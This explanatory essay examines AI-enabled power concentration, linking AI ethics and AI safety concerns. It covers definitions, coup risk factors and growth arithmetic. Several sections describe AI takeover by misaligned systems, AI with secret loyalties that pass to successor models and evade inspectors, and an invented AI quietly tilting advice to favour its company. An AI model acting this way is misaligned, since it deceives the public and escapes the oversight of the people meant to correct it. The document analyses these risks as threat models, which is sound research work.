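# AI-enabled power concentration as both an injustice and a catastrophe

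## The dispute over AI priorities and the case offered to settle it

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of AI by a government, a company or a small group to gain control over others. In its extreme form, this control severely disempowers most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Writers on AI policy discuss it as both an injustice and a catastrophe, which makes it relevant to an older dispute about which harms from AI deserve attention first.

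The dispute is mostly between two research communities. Researchers in what is usually called AI ethics study harms that existing systems cause, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance. Researchers in AI safety, as most of them use the term, study disasters that much more capable systems could cause. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which surveys 3,550 papers from the two fields, describes the conflict as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding.

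AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences and sorted the authors by the keywords in their work. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work with keywords from both fields. Some organizations are also hard to place in either community. AlgorithmWatch works on present and near-future problems, but in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it states that it takes long-term risks seriously too and objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets.

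### One grant, two uses

Suppose a foundation has one grant left and can fund only one of two projects. The first would audit the software a welfare agency uses to decide disability benefit claims. There is good reason to think this software wrongly rejects claims from some ethnic groups more often than from others. The second is research that might make a worldwide disaster slightly less likely.

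The audits address a diffuse harm, one spread over many people in small or moderate amounts. The research addresses a tail risk, an outcome that has a low or very uncertain probability but would be extremely harmful. People often compare the two by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the audits would almost certainly spare 2,000 people a wrongful refusal, and that the research would lower by one in a million the probability of a disaster that would ruin eight billion lives. In expectation the research then spares 8,000 people, four times as many, even if a refused claim counts as much as a ruined life. Yet by far the most likely result of the research grant is that it changes nothing. The comparison also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the research lowers the risk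 by one in ten million instead, it spares 800 people in expectation, fewer than the audits would. In *Catastrophic Risk*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Stefánsson remarks that experts who put a probability on human extinction from AI would readily accept that they are guessing.

Some people are also catastrophe-averse, meaning that they give a loss that falls all at once more weight than the same expected loss spread over many separate events. In Stefánsson's example, exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and every day there is a 1 in 155 chance of a train accident that kills 155 people. Both risks have an expected toll of one death a day, so someone who only adds up expected deaths will treat them alike, while a catastrophe-averse society will worry more about the trains. The case for the research grant can rest on expected value alone, but anyone who is catastrophe-averse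 will find it stronger.

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that it conflicts with a preference for spreading risk evenly, and Stefánsson gives a small example. Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village. Under one policy, Ann dies for certain. Under another, each of them has an independent one-in-two chance of dying. Both policies have an expected toll of one death. The second is fairer to Ann, who no longer carries the whole risk, but it brings a one-in-four chance that the village loses both doctors. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a follow-up in the same journal, reports that most people given choices roughly like this leaned towards avoiding the catastrophe. Not all later studies have found this.

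### The justice objection

Those who would fund the audits can accept the arithmetic and still object that the benefit claimants are identifiable people, already among the worst off, whom a public body is wronging now. They argue that a person who suffers a wrong has a claim on whoever can stop it, and that this claim is more than a harm to be added to a total. Putting the claimants second because strangers might suffer more in a disaster that may never come makes the people with least bear the burden of protecting everyone. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which equity waits until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. The wait has no obvious end, since another speculative risk can always replace the last.

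The objection also concerns who does the ranking. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the letter left out harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the mass theft of data for products that profit a handful. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter had cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." People who allocate research money seldom live on disability benefit. If they give low priority to a harm they will rarely suffer, benefit claimants have reason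 to distrust the ranking, even when every step of it looks neutral.

Critics often add that talk of future disasters draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined this claim premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. For instance, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had also grown or held steady. Their evidence runs only to 2024, one of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, and they concede that some distraction could occur. But the critics' objection does not depend on this claim. The foundation has a single grant, so if it pays for the research, the claimants go without their audit, whatever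 happens to public attention.

### The reply from scale and irreversibility

A defender of the research grant can concede that the agency wrongs the claimants and that this is urgent. The best reply rests on how many people the disaster would affect and whether anyone could repair the damage afterwards.

The argument from scale is that a worldwide disaster would harm disadvantaged people along with everyone else, and quite possibly more, since they have less to protect them. Caring most about the worst off is therefore not in itself a reason to neglect such a disaster. Funders have also reasoned from scale. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) cites the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that prioritized risks from advanced AI and explained that, other things equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply.

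Irreversibility probably matters more. If the agency's errors come to light next year, it can reopen the cases and pay the arrears, though that is poor compensation for a year without income. After a permanent disaster, nobody can compensate anyone. Delaying the audits therefore allows another year of injustice, while failing to prevent the disaster removes every later chance to correct injustice, including this one. Swoboda and colleagues argue similarly that if superintelligent AI, which greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain, does threaten humanity's existence, people will likely get one chance to respond correctly.

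The reply also addresses the complaint about ranking. People not yet born would lose most from a permanent disaster, and they have even less say over research budgets than benefit claimants do. Letting those who suffer present harms make the decision would therefore still leave out some of the people with most at stake, though this does not make the foundation's trustees impartial.

### Earlier attempts to join the two concerns

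Researchers had tried to reconcile the two sides well before the 2023 letter. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them through their mutual interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, went further and called the divide itself a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up now for problems like privacy and algorithmic bias could shape how later, much more powerful systems turn out, so those who worry about the long term should take an interest in them. Those who work on present problems could in turn use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This argument gives both camps a practical reason to read each other's work but leaves open which harm is worse.

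Prunkl and Whittlestone took apart the words "near-term" and "long-term" themselves. They found four separate questions underneath:

- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities);
- whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further off (impacts);
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones (certainty);
- whether to study harms of every size or concentrate on the very largest (extremity).

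Each question is a matter of degree, and the answers can differ. A researcher may study the distant effects of systems that exist today, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that people overlook such work when they fail to distinguish capabilities from impacts. They asked, for example, whether injustices that spread through present algorithms could have very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, a harm from the ethics list would have the permanence that concerns people on the safety side.

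Prunkl and Whittlestone did not expect better vocabulary to end the disagreement. Some of it is empirical, about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare, and some is moral, about whether people owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later, and whether the worst off should come first. They observe that someone who puts the worst off first will probably choose to work on fairness, whatever they think about certainty and extremity.

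*Bridging the gap*, a later paper, proposes working around such moral differences through an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy. This is a legal concept in which parties agree on a measure while still disagreeing about the principles behind it.

### The bridging argument

Concentrated power is a natural candidate for an agreement of that sort because both sides already count it among their concerns, though it is central to neither. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists the private concentration of power and resources, along with bias and misinformation, among the topics that concern fairness researchers and that AI safety researchers often treat as marginal. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction, because most discussion of AI does, but they note that philosophers who write about existential risk also count an unrecoverable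 dystopia.

The bridging argument tries to move concentrated power from the edge of both lists to the top. It runs as follows:

1. AI could give a small group entrenched control, that is, control from which it would be very hard to remove them.
2. Such control would be a grave injustice, continuous with injustices that exist now.
3. It would also be a catastrophe by the standards that people already apply to tail risks.
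4. What is grave on both counts deserves priority from both sides.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about technology and institutions. The word "continuous" is important in premise 2. A disabled claimant who cannot find out why the software refused her, or get anyone to reconsider, is already subject to a power she cannot contest. The argument is that entrenched control would put nearly everyone in her position, so people who care about her case should see the larger danger as part of the same concern. Premise 3 has to meet the futurist's own standard, which is that the harm must be vast and very hard to undo. Premise 4 requires that the danger rank high on each list, since a problem could appear on both and still deserve little money from either side.

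"Bridging" can refer to either of two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that the two sides share one priority. The foundation could then fund a third project, against entrenched control, and the advocate of the audits and the advocate of the research would both have reason to approve, though each may reject the other's grounds. They could still disagree about audits and disasters when the next grant came up. The stronger conclusion is that justice and catastrophe prevention are no longer opposed, so the foundation no longer has to make a general choice between them.

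Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that "bridging" can mean connecting communities, connecting worldviews or finding shared problems, and they argue for finding shared problems. The weak conclusion requires only that. The strong one comes close to requiring a shared worldview, and anyone who defends it has to address all the other items on the two lists, where the worst injustice and the worst catastrophe may differ.

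## What counts as extreme power concentration

The bridging argument is about entrenched control by a small group, so assessing it requires knowing which situations count. Monopolies, dictatorships and great fortunes all concentrate power to some degree, but most are neither new nor permanent.

The usual starting point is the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can get his way even when others resist, whatever that probability rests on. It could rest on soldiers, money, charm or better software. Weber thought this too broad for most purposes, so he added the narrower concept of "imperative control", the probability that a given group will obey a command. In his example, a big bank can force other banks into a cartel. That gives it power over them, but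 it has imperative control only if its managers can issue orders that the other banks obey simply because they are orders. He adds that the boundary between the two is gradual in practice, like the one between debt and debt slavery.

Weber's definition is about power over other people, or "power-over". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* contrasts this with "power-to", the ability to do something. A hospital that uses AI to treat more patients gains power-to and takes nothing from anyone. Worries about concentration mainly concern power-over, but a large enough lead in power-to can become power-over. If only one company can make a vital medicine, it can set terms for everyone who needs it.

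### Three components

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They consider power concentration extreme if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the power is enough to severely disempower a majority of people, and this disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

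The acquisition component requires that AI enable the actor to gain power. The actor may have better models than anyone else, or more of the hardware that runs them. It may also combine AI with an existing advantage, as when a government adds AI to its security services. A general who seizes power with tanks and secret police, without using AI, falls outside the definition even if his rule is cruel.

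People can be disempowered by losing political influence, income and bargaining power, protection from force, or reliable access to information. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme risk as "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people". A majority of the world's eight billion people is more than four billion. No country has that many inhabitants, so a regime that controls only its own population cannot qualify.

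Stead and Hobbs list several ways AI could entrench a ruler, each of which would disable a check that has limited or removed rulers in the past. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and senior officials who might otherwise turn on a leader. Automation could deprive ordinary people of the leverage they have as workers and soldiers. A lasting lead in AI could rule out a challenge from a rival country or company. Values built into AI systems could outlive the ruler who chose them, and a society could come to depend on those systems so heavily that it has no alternative. An automated staff would also spare a ruler a problem that Weber described. He observed that ruling a large number of people normally requires a reliable staff, and that the bond between a chief and his staff is unstable if it rests on material interest alone.

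### All of the important decisions

Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought wrote the article *Extreme power concentration* for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers. She worries that a handful of people might one day make every important decision about the future.

The 80,000 Hours definition is stricter than Stead and Hobbs's in one respect and looser in another. Suppose a regime permanently strips five billion people of any political or economic influence while a few strong states remain independent. Stead and Hobbs would count this as extreme, but the 80,000 Hours definition would not, because the independent states still make some important decisions. Now suppose a clique makes all the important decisions in the world for ten years and then falls. This meets the 80,000 Hours definition but not Stead and Hobbs's, because the clique never entrenched itself.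 80,000 Hours thinks such power would probably be hard to reverse, but doesn't make that part of its definition. The bridging argument needs entrenchment from its first premise onwards, so Stead and Hobbs's three-part definition suits it better.

Hadshar's article shows how far the present world is from extreme power concentration. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. No institution makes all the important decisions, so even a successful coup in the most powerful country would be only a step towards extreme concentration.

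Extreme power concentration could also look quite ordinary. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe. Voters, who are getting richer, go along with this.

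### Neighbouring problems

That scenario separates concentrated power from unequal wealth, which many people treat as a single problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on the judgements of 272 experts, groups them in one category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The two tend to go together, since money buys influence, which brings in more money. But Hadshar's voters are comfortable and have no say, while the citizens of a very unequal country may still be able to vote out their government and tax the rich. Market dominance can also fall short of extreme concentration, as in the case of Weber's bank.

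Ordinary authoritarian rule is closer to extreme power concentration. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so arguably most of humanity already lacks political power. However, they live under many separate governments, which compete with one another and depend on their own people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains the worst abuses.

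In an AI takeover, AI systems that pursue their own aims seize control. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Hadshar's, compares this with a human seizure of power in a passage quoted in *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post with a similar title to her article. Both scenarios begin with the development of superhuman AI. In one, the AI is misaligned and takes power for itself; in the other, a small group controls the AI, which takes power for them. It may not always be clear who ends up in charge, because a dictator who relies on AI for all his information and advice may have given it more power than he realizes. 80,000 Hours restricts its article to power in human hands but acknowledges that many scenarios would involve some of both.

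Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case to classify. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems no longer need people, and people lose much of their ability to steer them. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to firms that do not. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which weakens the institutions that might have slowed the process.

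Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Either can happen without anyone planning it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but actual power has moved to processes indifferent to them. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis depends on AI continuing to improve, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

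Gradual disempowerment differs from a power grab in that people lose influence without anyone seizing it. A power grab can also be gradual, as when a president spends ten years dismantling the courts.

### Five cases

The three components give different results for five cases that people might describe as concentrated power.

| Case | AI enables an actor to gain power | A majority of people lose power | The loss is entrenched |
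|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant chip supplier | Yes | No | No |
| A present-day surveillance state | Partly | At home, but not worldwide | No |
| An elected government with sole control of the best AI | Yes | Depends on how it uses the AI | Not yet |
| A generous ruler whom nobody can remove | Yes | Yes, if he makes the decisions | Yes |
| An automated economy that nobody steers | No | Yes | Yes |

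Demand for AI has made Nvidia rich and hard for chip buyers to avoid. Stead and Hobbs put its share of the AI chip market at 83% in early 2026. Its customers may pay too much or wait too long, but most people do not lose their political voice or their livelihood as a result. Nvidia would come much closer to meeting the definition if it could make governments obey by threatening to cut off systems that their hospitals and armies rely on. Currently, governments can regulate it and its customers can pay for alternatives.

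The surveillance state only partly meets the acquisition component, because AI adds to power that the government mostly gained by other means. Its citizens may well be unable to organize or speak freely, but officers still have to carry out the arrests, and they can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. If machines replaced the officers, the regime might entrench itself, but it still would not count as extreme power concentration because it rules only one country. It seems odd to deny that a permanent tyranny over a billion people is extreme. Anyone who rejects this exclusion can apply the majority test within a single country, but the category would then cover many more cases and be less clearly a threat to the whole world.

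Sole control of the best AI could lead to extreme power concentration even under an elected government. Such a government looks safer because voters and courts can restrain it, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that government centralization could put these capabilities in the hands of a few officials, so those restraints might not last. Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Suppose the country holds 4% of the world's population, roughly the American share. If its government uses AI to dictate trade and military terms to everyone else, the other 96%, who have no vote there, lose power even while elections at home remain free. A change of government would replace the leaders but might leave the country's dominance intact. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accordingly lists a single country, a single company and a single person as places where almost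 all global power could end up.

Suppose a ruler has gained control of the whole world through AI and nobody can remove him. He provides everyone with excellent housing and medical care, but he decides all public questions himself. This case meets every component. People have no part in decisions about their own society and no way to get one. One can agree that power in this world is extremely concentrated and still hold that a reliably kind ruler does no harm, on the view that political power matters only as protection against mistreatment. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that view, which bears on how bad the situation is.

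The automated economy falls short of extreme power concentration for the opposite reason. Nearly everyone has lost influence, and there may be no way back, but no actor has gained what they lost. Even the companies' owners do not decide where the economy goes if any owner who slows production for the sake of human needs goes out of business. If a few owners kept real control while everyone else lost it, the case would count as extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours notes that the same dynamics could lead to either result.

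The bridging argument's first premise is about a small group, so the argument does not cover an economy that nobody steers, even though Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment of that kind as an existential catastrophe. A person who worries about irreversible loss has as much reason to fear such an economy as to fear the concentration of power in a small group.

### Where "extreme" begins

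Power comes in degrees, and the key terms in the definition, "small group", "severely" and "meaningfully contested", are all vague. Hadshar, in the 80,000 Hours interview, calls the influence of today's largest companies "moderate" concentration and describes a spectrum of outcomes, from a fairly broad set of organizations mattering more than elections to only a handful of people doing so. *Extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong post, says that power will probably concentrate along a continuum as AI becomes more capable, and so leaves its definition of advanced AI somewhat vague. It favours an economic definition, on which capital becomes a "gross substitute" for labour. Roughly, this means that firms replace people with machines as machines become cheaper, whereas earlier technology mostly made people more useful. This definition would help identify when workers are losing their leverage,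 but not who gains from it or when their power becomes extreme.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite indicator of how power is shifting among the groups that build AI or are affected by it. Such an index could show that power is becoming more concentrated, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of power and what value counts as extreme.

Entrenchment is also a matter of degree, and there is no point at which a regime becomes "very hard to remove". As an illustration, suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year. If that chance is 5%, the regime has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If it is 1%, the regime has about a 37% chance of lasting that long, and if it is 0.1%, about a 90% chance.

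Some cases are clear even though the boundary is vague, but the vagueness makes it easy to argue carelessly. Someone can use a low threshold to show that extreme concentration is likely, pointing to a few dominant companies, and then a high one to show that it would be terrible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful safeguard by holding that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that one also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For any proposed case, then, one can ask which of elections, courts, strikes, disobedient officials, foreign rivals and the ruler's death would still work as a correction. The answers will also be matters of degree, but it is easier to find evidence about whether officials would disobey an order than about whether a situation is "extreme".

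### Power that nobody uses

Stead and Hobbs write that power causes harm only when an actor exercises it in a way that disempowers others. Theorists of domination would disagree, since they hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere with her at will, even if he never does.

If the generous ruler retired and let an elected parliament run everything, his AI systems would still carry out any order he gave, and nobody could remove him. He would no longer disempower anyone if disempowerment requires exercising power. A theorist of domination would answer that he still does, because the parliament sits only as long as he permits it.

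Stead and Hobbs's definition of power seems to favour this answer. They define power as an ability, which people keep even when they are not using it. Weber's probability works the same way, and *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) analyses social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes. Before the ruler rose, the voters could sometimes get what they wanted over the resistance of the powerful, but now they can get nothing that he opposes. By the standard that Stead and Hobbs apply to the ruler, the voters have lost power even if he has not yet given an order.

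Counting every unused capacity as extreme power concentration might include far too much. Some governments have enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity, yet few people would say that these governments have thereby disempowered a majority of the world. But a government that needs officers to launch its missiles and expects retaliation cannot use them at will. To count, then, a capacity must be unchecked, and Hadshar's shorter description of the danger, in *New 80k problem profile*, refers to "unchecked power over everyone else".

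Whether an elected government counts then depends on the checks on it. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines a head of state who pushes for government and military AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the constitution or the law. Suppose he succeeds and never cancels an election. A theorist of domination would say that the voters lost their power when the systems became loyal to him. Stead and Hobbs would find no disempowerment yet, but they could still want to prevent the arrangement, because he might first visibly use this power to cancel an election, and by then nobody may be able to stop him. Both sides can therefore support the same precaution, though they would still disagree about whether the subjects of the ruler in his garden have already lost their power or only risk losing it.

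## How AI could concentrate power, and how likely it is

Rulers need other people to guard borders, collect taxes and arrest opponents, and those people may refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hard-liners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Refusal is usually less dramatic. An official delays an order she thinks is illegal, workers strike, and taxpayers hide their income or emigrate.

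Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always rested on people's cooperation. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, though the essay gives only his own views. A state needs soldiers, police and a bureaucracy to use force, and it pays for them by taxing what people earn or produce. Ball worries that autonomous machines could replace the soldiers and police, software could replace much of the bureaucracy, and data centres could supply the revenue. Rulers would then have little reason to bargain with the public.

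Large projects depend on people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate, according to 80,000 Hours. Leaders of projects on that scale have to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A small group with a large AI workforce could do the same work without convincing so many people.

Losing this check would not by itself put anyone in charge. 80,000 Hours describes three ways a few people might take power: seizing control of existing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, and interfering with what everyone else knows. The experts it consulted disagree about which matters most.

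### Seizing control of an institution

Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors for a seizure of power: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

An AI workforce loyal to one leader would replace the people who might disobey him. Suppose a president orders the security services to detain judges who are about to rule against him. Today, hundreds of officers would have to go along with this, and each would have to consider what would happen to her if the president lost. AI systems doing the officers' work would refuse the order if their developers had built them to follow the law, but would carry it out if they had been built to obey the president. A government could openly choose systems that obey the president, since armies already expect soldiers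 to follow the chain of command.

An AI system with a secret loyalty is covertly disposed to serve a particular person or group against its stated purpose. The threat could come from inside the company that builds the system. For example, a defence ministry might buy AI that it believes follows the law but that actually serves the company's chief executive. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, such a loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. 80,000 Hours says only that secret loyalties may become possible as AI advances. The danger would depend largely on whether outsiders could detect them, which would be hardest if the company had much better AI than its inspectors.

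Exclusive access to AI matters because it lets plotters do things that others can't. AI may not help them much if the officials who want to stop a coup have AI that is just as good. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. She expects that institutions will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to detect fraud or to repair software flaws before someone exploits them. A group whose AI was far better than the defenders' would have an advantage that no law could offset. Some gap already exists, since companies use some models without releasing them to the public.

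These risk factors make each other worse. A company with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide a loyalty built into its systems, and a president with an obedient AI workforce could order it to keep the best AI from everyone else.

Mature democracies almost never have coups, and they rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. But that record comes from a world in which plotters needed many helpers, so it is weak evidence about a world in which they don't. Legitimacy and multiple centres of authority also protect democracies. For example, a state governor can refuse to recognize a usurper. But this refusal matters mainly because police and officials follow the governor, so automation could remove that protection as well.

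It is harder to say how much automation a coup would require. An automated army may be unnecessary, because in several historical cases a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the military to stand aside. But most powerful people have good reason to oppose military AI that obeys one person, since generals and legislators would be among the first to lose their influence. 80,000 Hours hopes that militaries will be cautious about autonomous systems but worries that competition or conflict between great powers could rush them into deployment. As long as people operate most weapons and staff most offices, plotters still need their cooperation.

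### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Citizens could also lose their influence without a coup. In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that advanced AI could give powerful people everywhere an incentive to invest in machines instead of people. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that affects many oil-rich countries. A government funded by oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing the public much, so it gains little by educating people and can often ignore them.

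Like the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, the argument assumes that AI comes to do most work better and more cheaply than people. Income then moves from workers to the owners of AI systems, chips and other capital, so the government has to raise most of its revenue from those owners. Spending on schools and hospitals no longer pays for itself by making workers more productive. But the government still has to care what AI companies want, because they could move their data centres elsewhere.

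*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes a historical version of this argument from the blog No Set Gauge. Modern states need strong economies to compete with one another, and strong economies have needed educated people who can move about and make their own decisions. Once these people have enough power, they demand democracy and then a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour would remove this pressure, though the post allows that established democracies might continue for some time out of habit.

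The best objection to the intelligence curse is that governments already spend heavily on people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few democratic politicians dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Norway, another counterexample, is rich in oil but is one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil. So the curse is better understood as a pressure on governments than as a prediction about what every government will do.

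The comparison with pensioners is limited, because pensioners live among working people who pay taxes, run public services and expect to retire themselves. If nobody worked, the whole electorate would depend on the vote alone. The vote might also become less useful. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could change the economy too quickly for elections to have much influence, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their wealth to weaken political resistance. People also have to enforce an election result. A defeated president with loyal machines might not leave, so the economic route makes the coup route more dangerous.

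Even under the intelligence curse, income from AI could go to millions of shareholders and pension funds, many of them with conflicting interests. The curse alone therefore does not explain why one group would pull ahead of the rest. The usual explanation is compound growth.

### A growth example

Suppose one country produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share. AI lets its economy grow by 30% a year, while the rest of the world continues to grow by 3%. At the start, the country produces one third as much as everyone else combined. That ratio increases each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262, so after t years it is:

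ratio = (1/3) × 1.262^t

To have 99% of world output, the country must produce 99 times as much as the rest of the world combined. Solving 1.262^t = 297 gives t = ln 297 / ln 1.262, or about 24.5 years. The country passes half of world output in the fifth year and 90% in the fifteenth.

This can happen without anyone else becoming poorer. After 25 years, the rest of the world produces about twice as much as it did at the start, but its share of total output is below 1%, so it has much less to bargain or fight with.

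The result depends mostly on how long the difference in growth lasts. If the rest of the world acquires the same technology after one year and also grows by 30% a year from then on, the leader's share stops at about 30%. If it takes five years, the share stops at about 52%, and if it takes ten, at about 77%. A brief lead therefore changes the leader's share little, even with growth this fast. To reach 99%, the leader must stop everyone else from buying, copying or stealing its technology for almost 25 years.

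Several other assumptions are just as important. An economy that grows by 30% a year for 25 years becomes about 700 times larger, which would require enormous amounts of energy and materials. Some of the energy and materials would have to come from abroad, and foreign owners could demand a share of the gains. Rival governments, some with nuclear weapons, would have to lose their position without using force. A company starting with 1% of world output, more than any company has now, would need about 40 years rather than 25 at the same growth rates.

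Most importantly, a country's share of output doesn't by itself give a small group control. If the country's citizens shared its income and voted on how to use it, the country would dominate the world, but no small group would be in charge. The growth example leads to extreme power concentration only if a few people also control the country, perhaps through a coup or because the government no longer needs its citizens.

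There is a similar debate about individual wealth. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once AI and robots can replace all human labour, inequality could grow without limit, because the people who invest most successfully would own an ever larger share of everything. *Dos Capital*, a reply, agrees that this conclusion follows from their premises but points out several they leave unstated: people must still own most of the capital and be able to control the AI systems that manage it, and governments must respect property claims of any size. If those premises fail, people may face more serious problems than how wealth is distributed among them.

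The No Set Gauge essay also starts from the idea that AI does all the work, but it assumes that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return. Everyone's wealth would then grow at the same rate, and each person's share would stay where it was when AI took over the work. Such a world would be very unequal and static, but nobody would come close to owning everything. The two arguments differ on whether some owners can keep earning higher returns than others, much as the growth example depends on whether one country can keep growing faster than the rest.

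### Control over information

People who still have votes and jobs can resist a concentration of power, but only if they notice it. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a council that oversees all AI development in the United States. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main competitor. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States. Members of the public ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from one of the two merging companies, and hear persuasive arguments for the merger. The proposal is quietly dropped. Apex's AI has been tilting the advice in the company's favour, but no system available to outsiders is good enough to detect it. The oligarchs in Hadshar's 80,000 Hours interview also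 rely on this kind of influence.

A UK government study found that AI is already more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers and other skilled persuaders. This is strong evidence about AI's effect in individual conversations, but weaker evidence about its effect on whole societies. When rival parties have equally persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. The danger is greater if one group controls most of the AI systems people use for advice.

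AI could also make citizens harder to fool. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario in which people use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Few voters do this now because it takes time and expertise. The paper also describes a bad scenario resembling George Orwell's *1984*, where the state watches people through their television screens. AI could do this watching without the human watchers that Orwell's state needed.

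Which scenario is more likely depends partly on who supplies the AI. If voters can choose among many independent advisers, they can compare answers, and a biased answer will tend to stand out. Comparing answers would not have helped in the Apex story, because both suppliers wanted the merger. Control over information would probably not keep a small group in power for long if other people still had the means to remove it. But that control could delay their response until they had lost those means.

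### How likely it is

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026). The paper gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

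More than half of this risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The routes for company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice the threat and stop it.

That reasoning is plausible for now, but it might not stay so. Cotra expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on AI for its defence. A government whose army relies on one company's systems may see the danger but be unable to act. The 8% also does not measure how much AI companies matter in general, because a company that helps a president take power does not have to get past the government.

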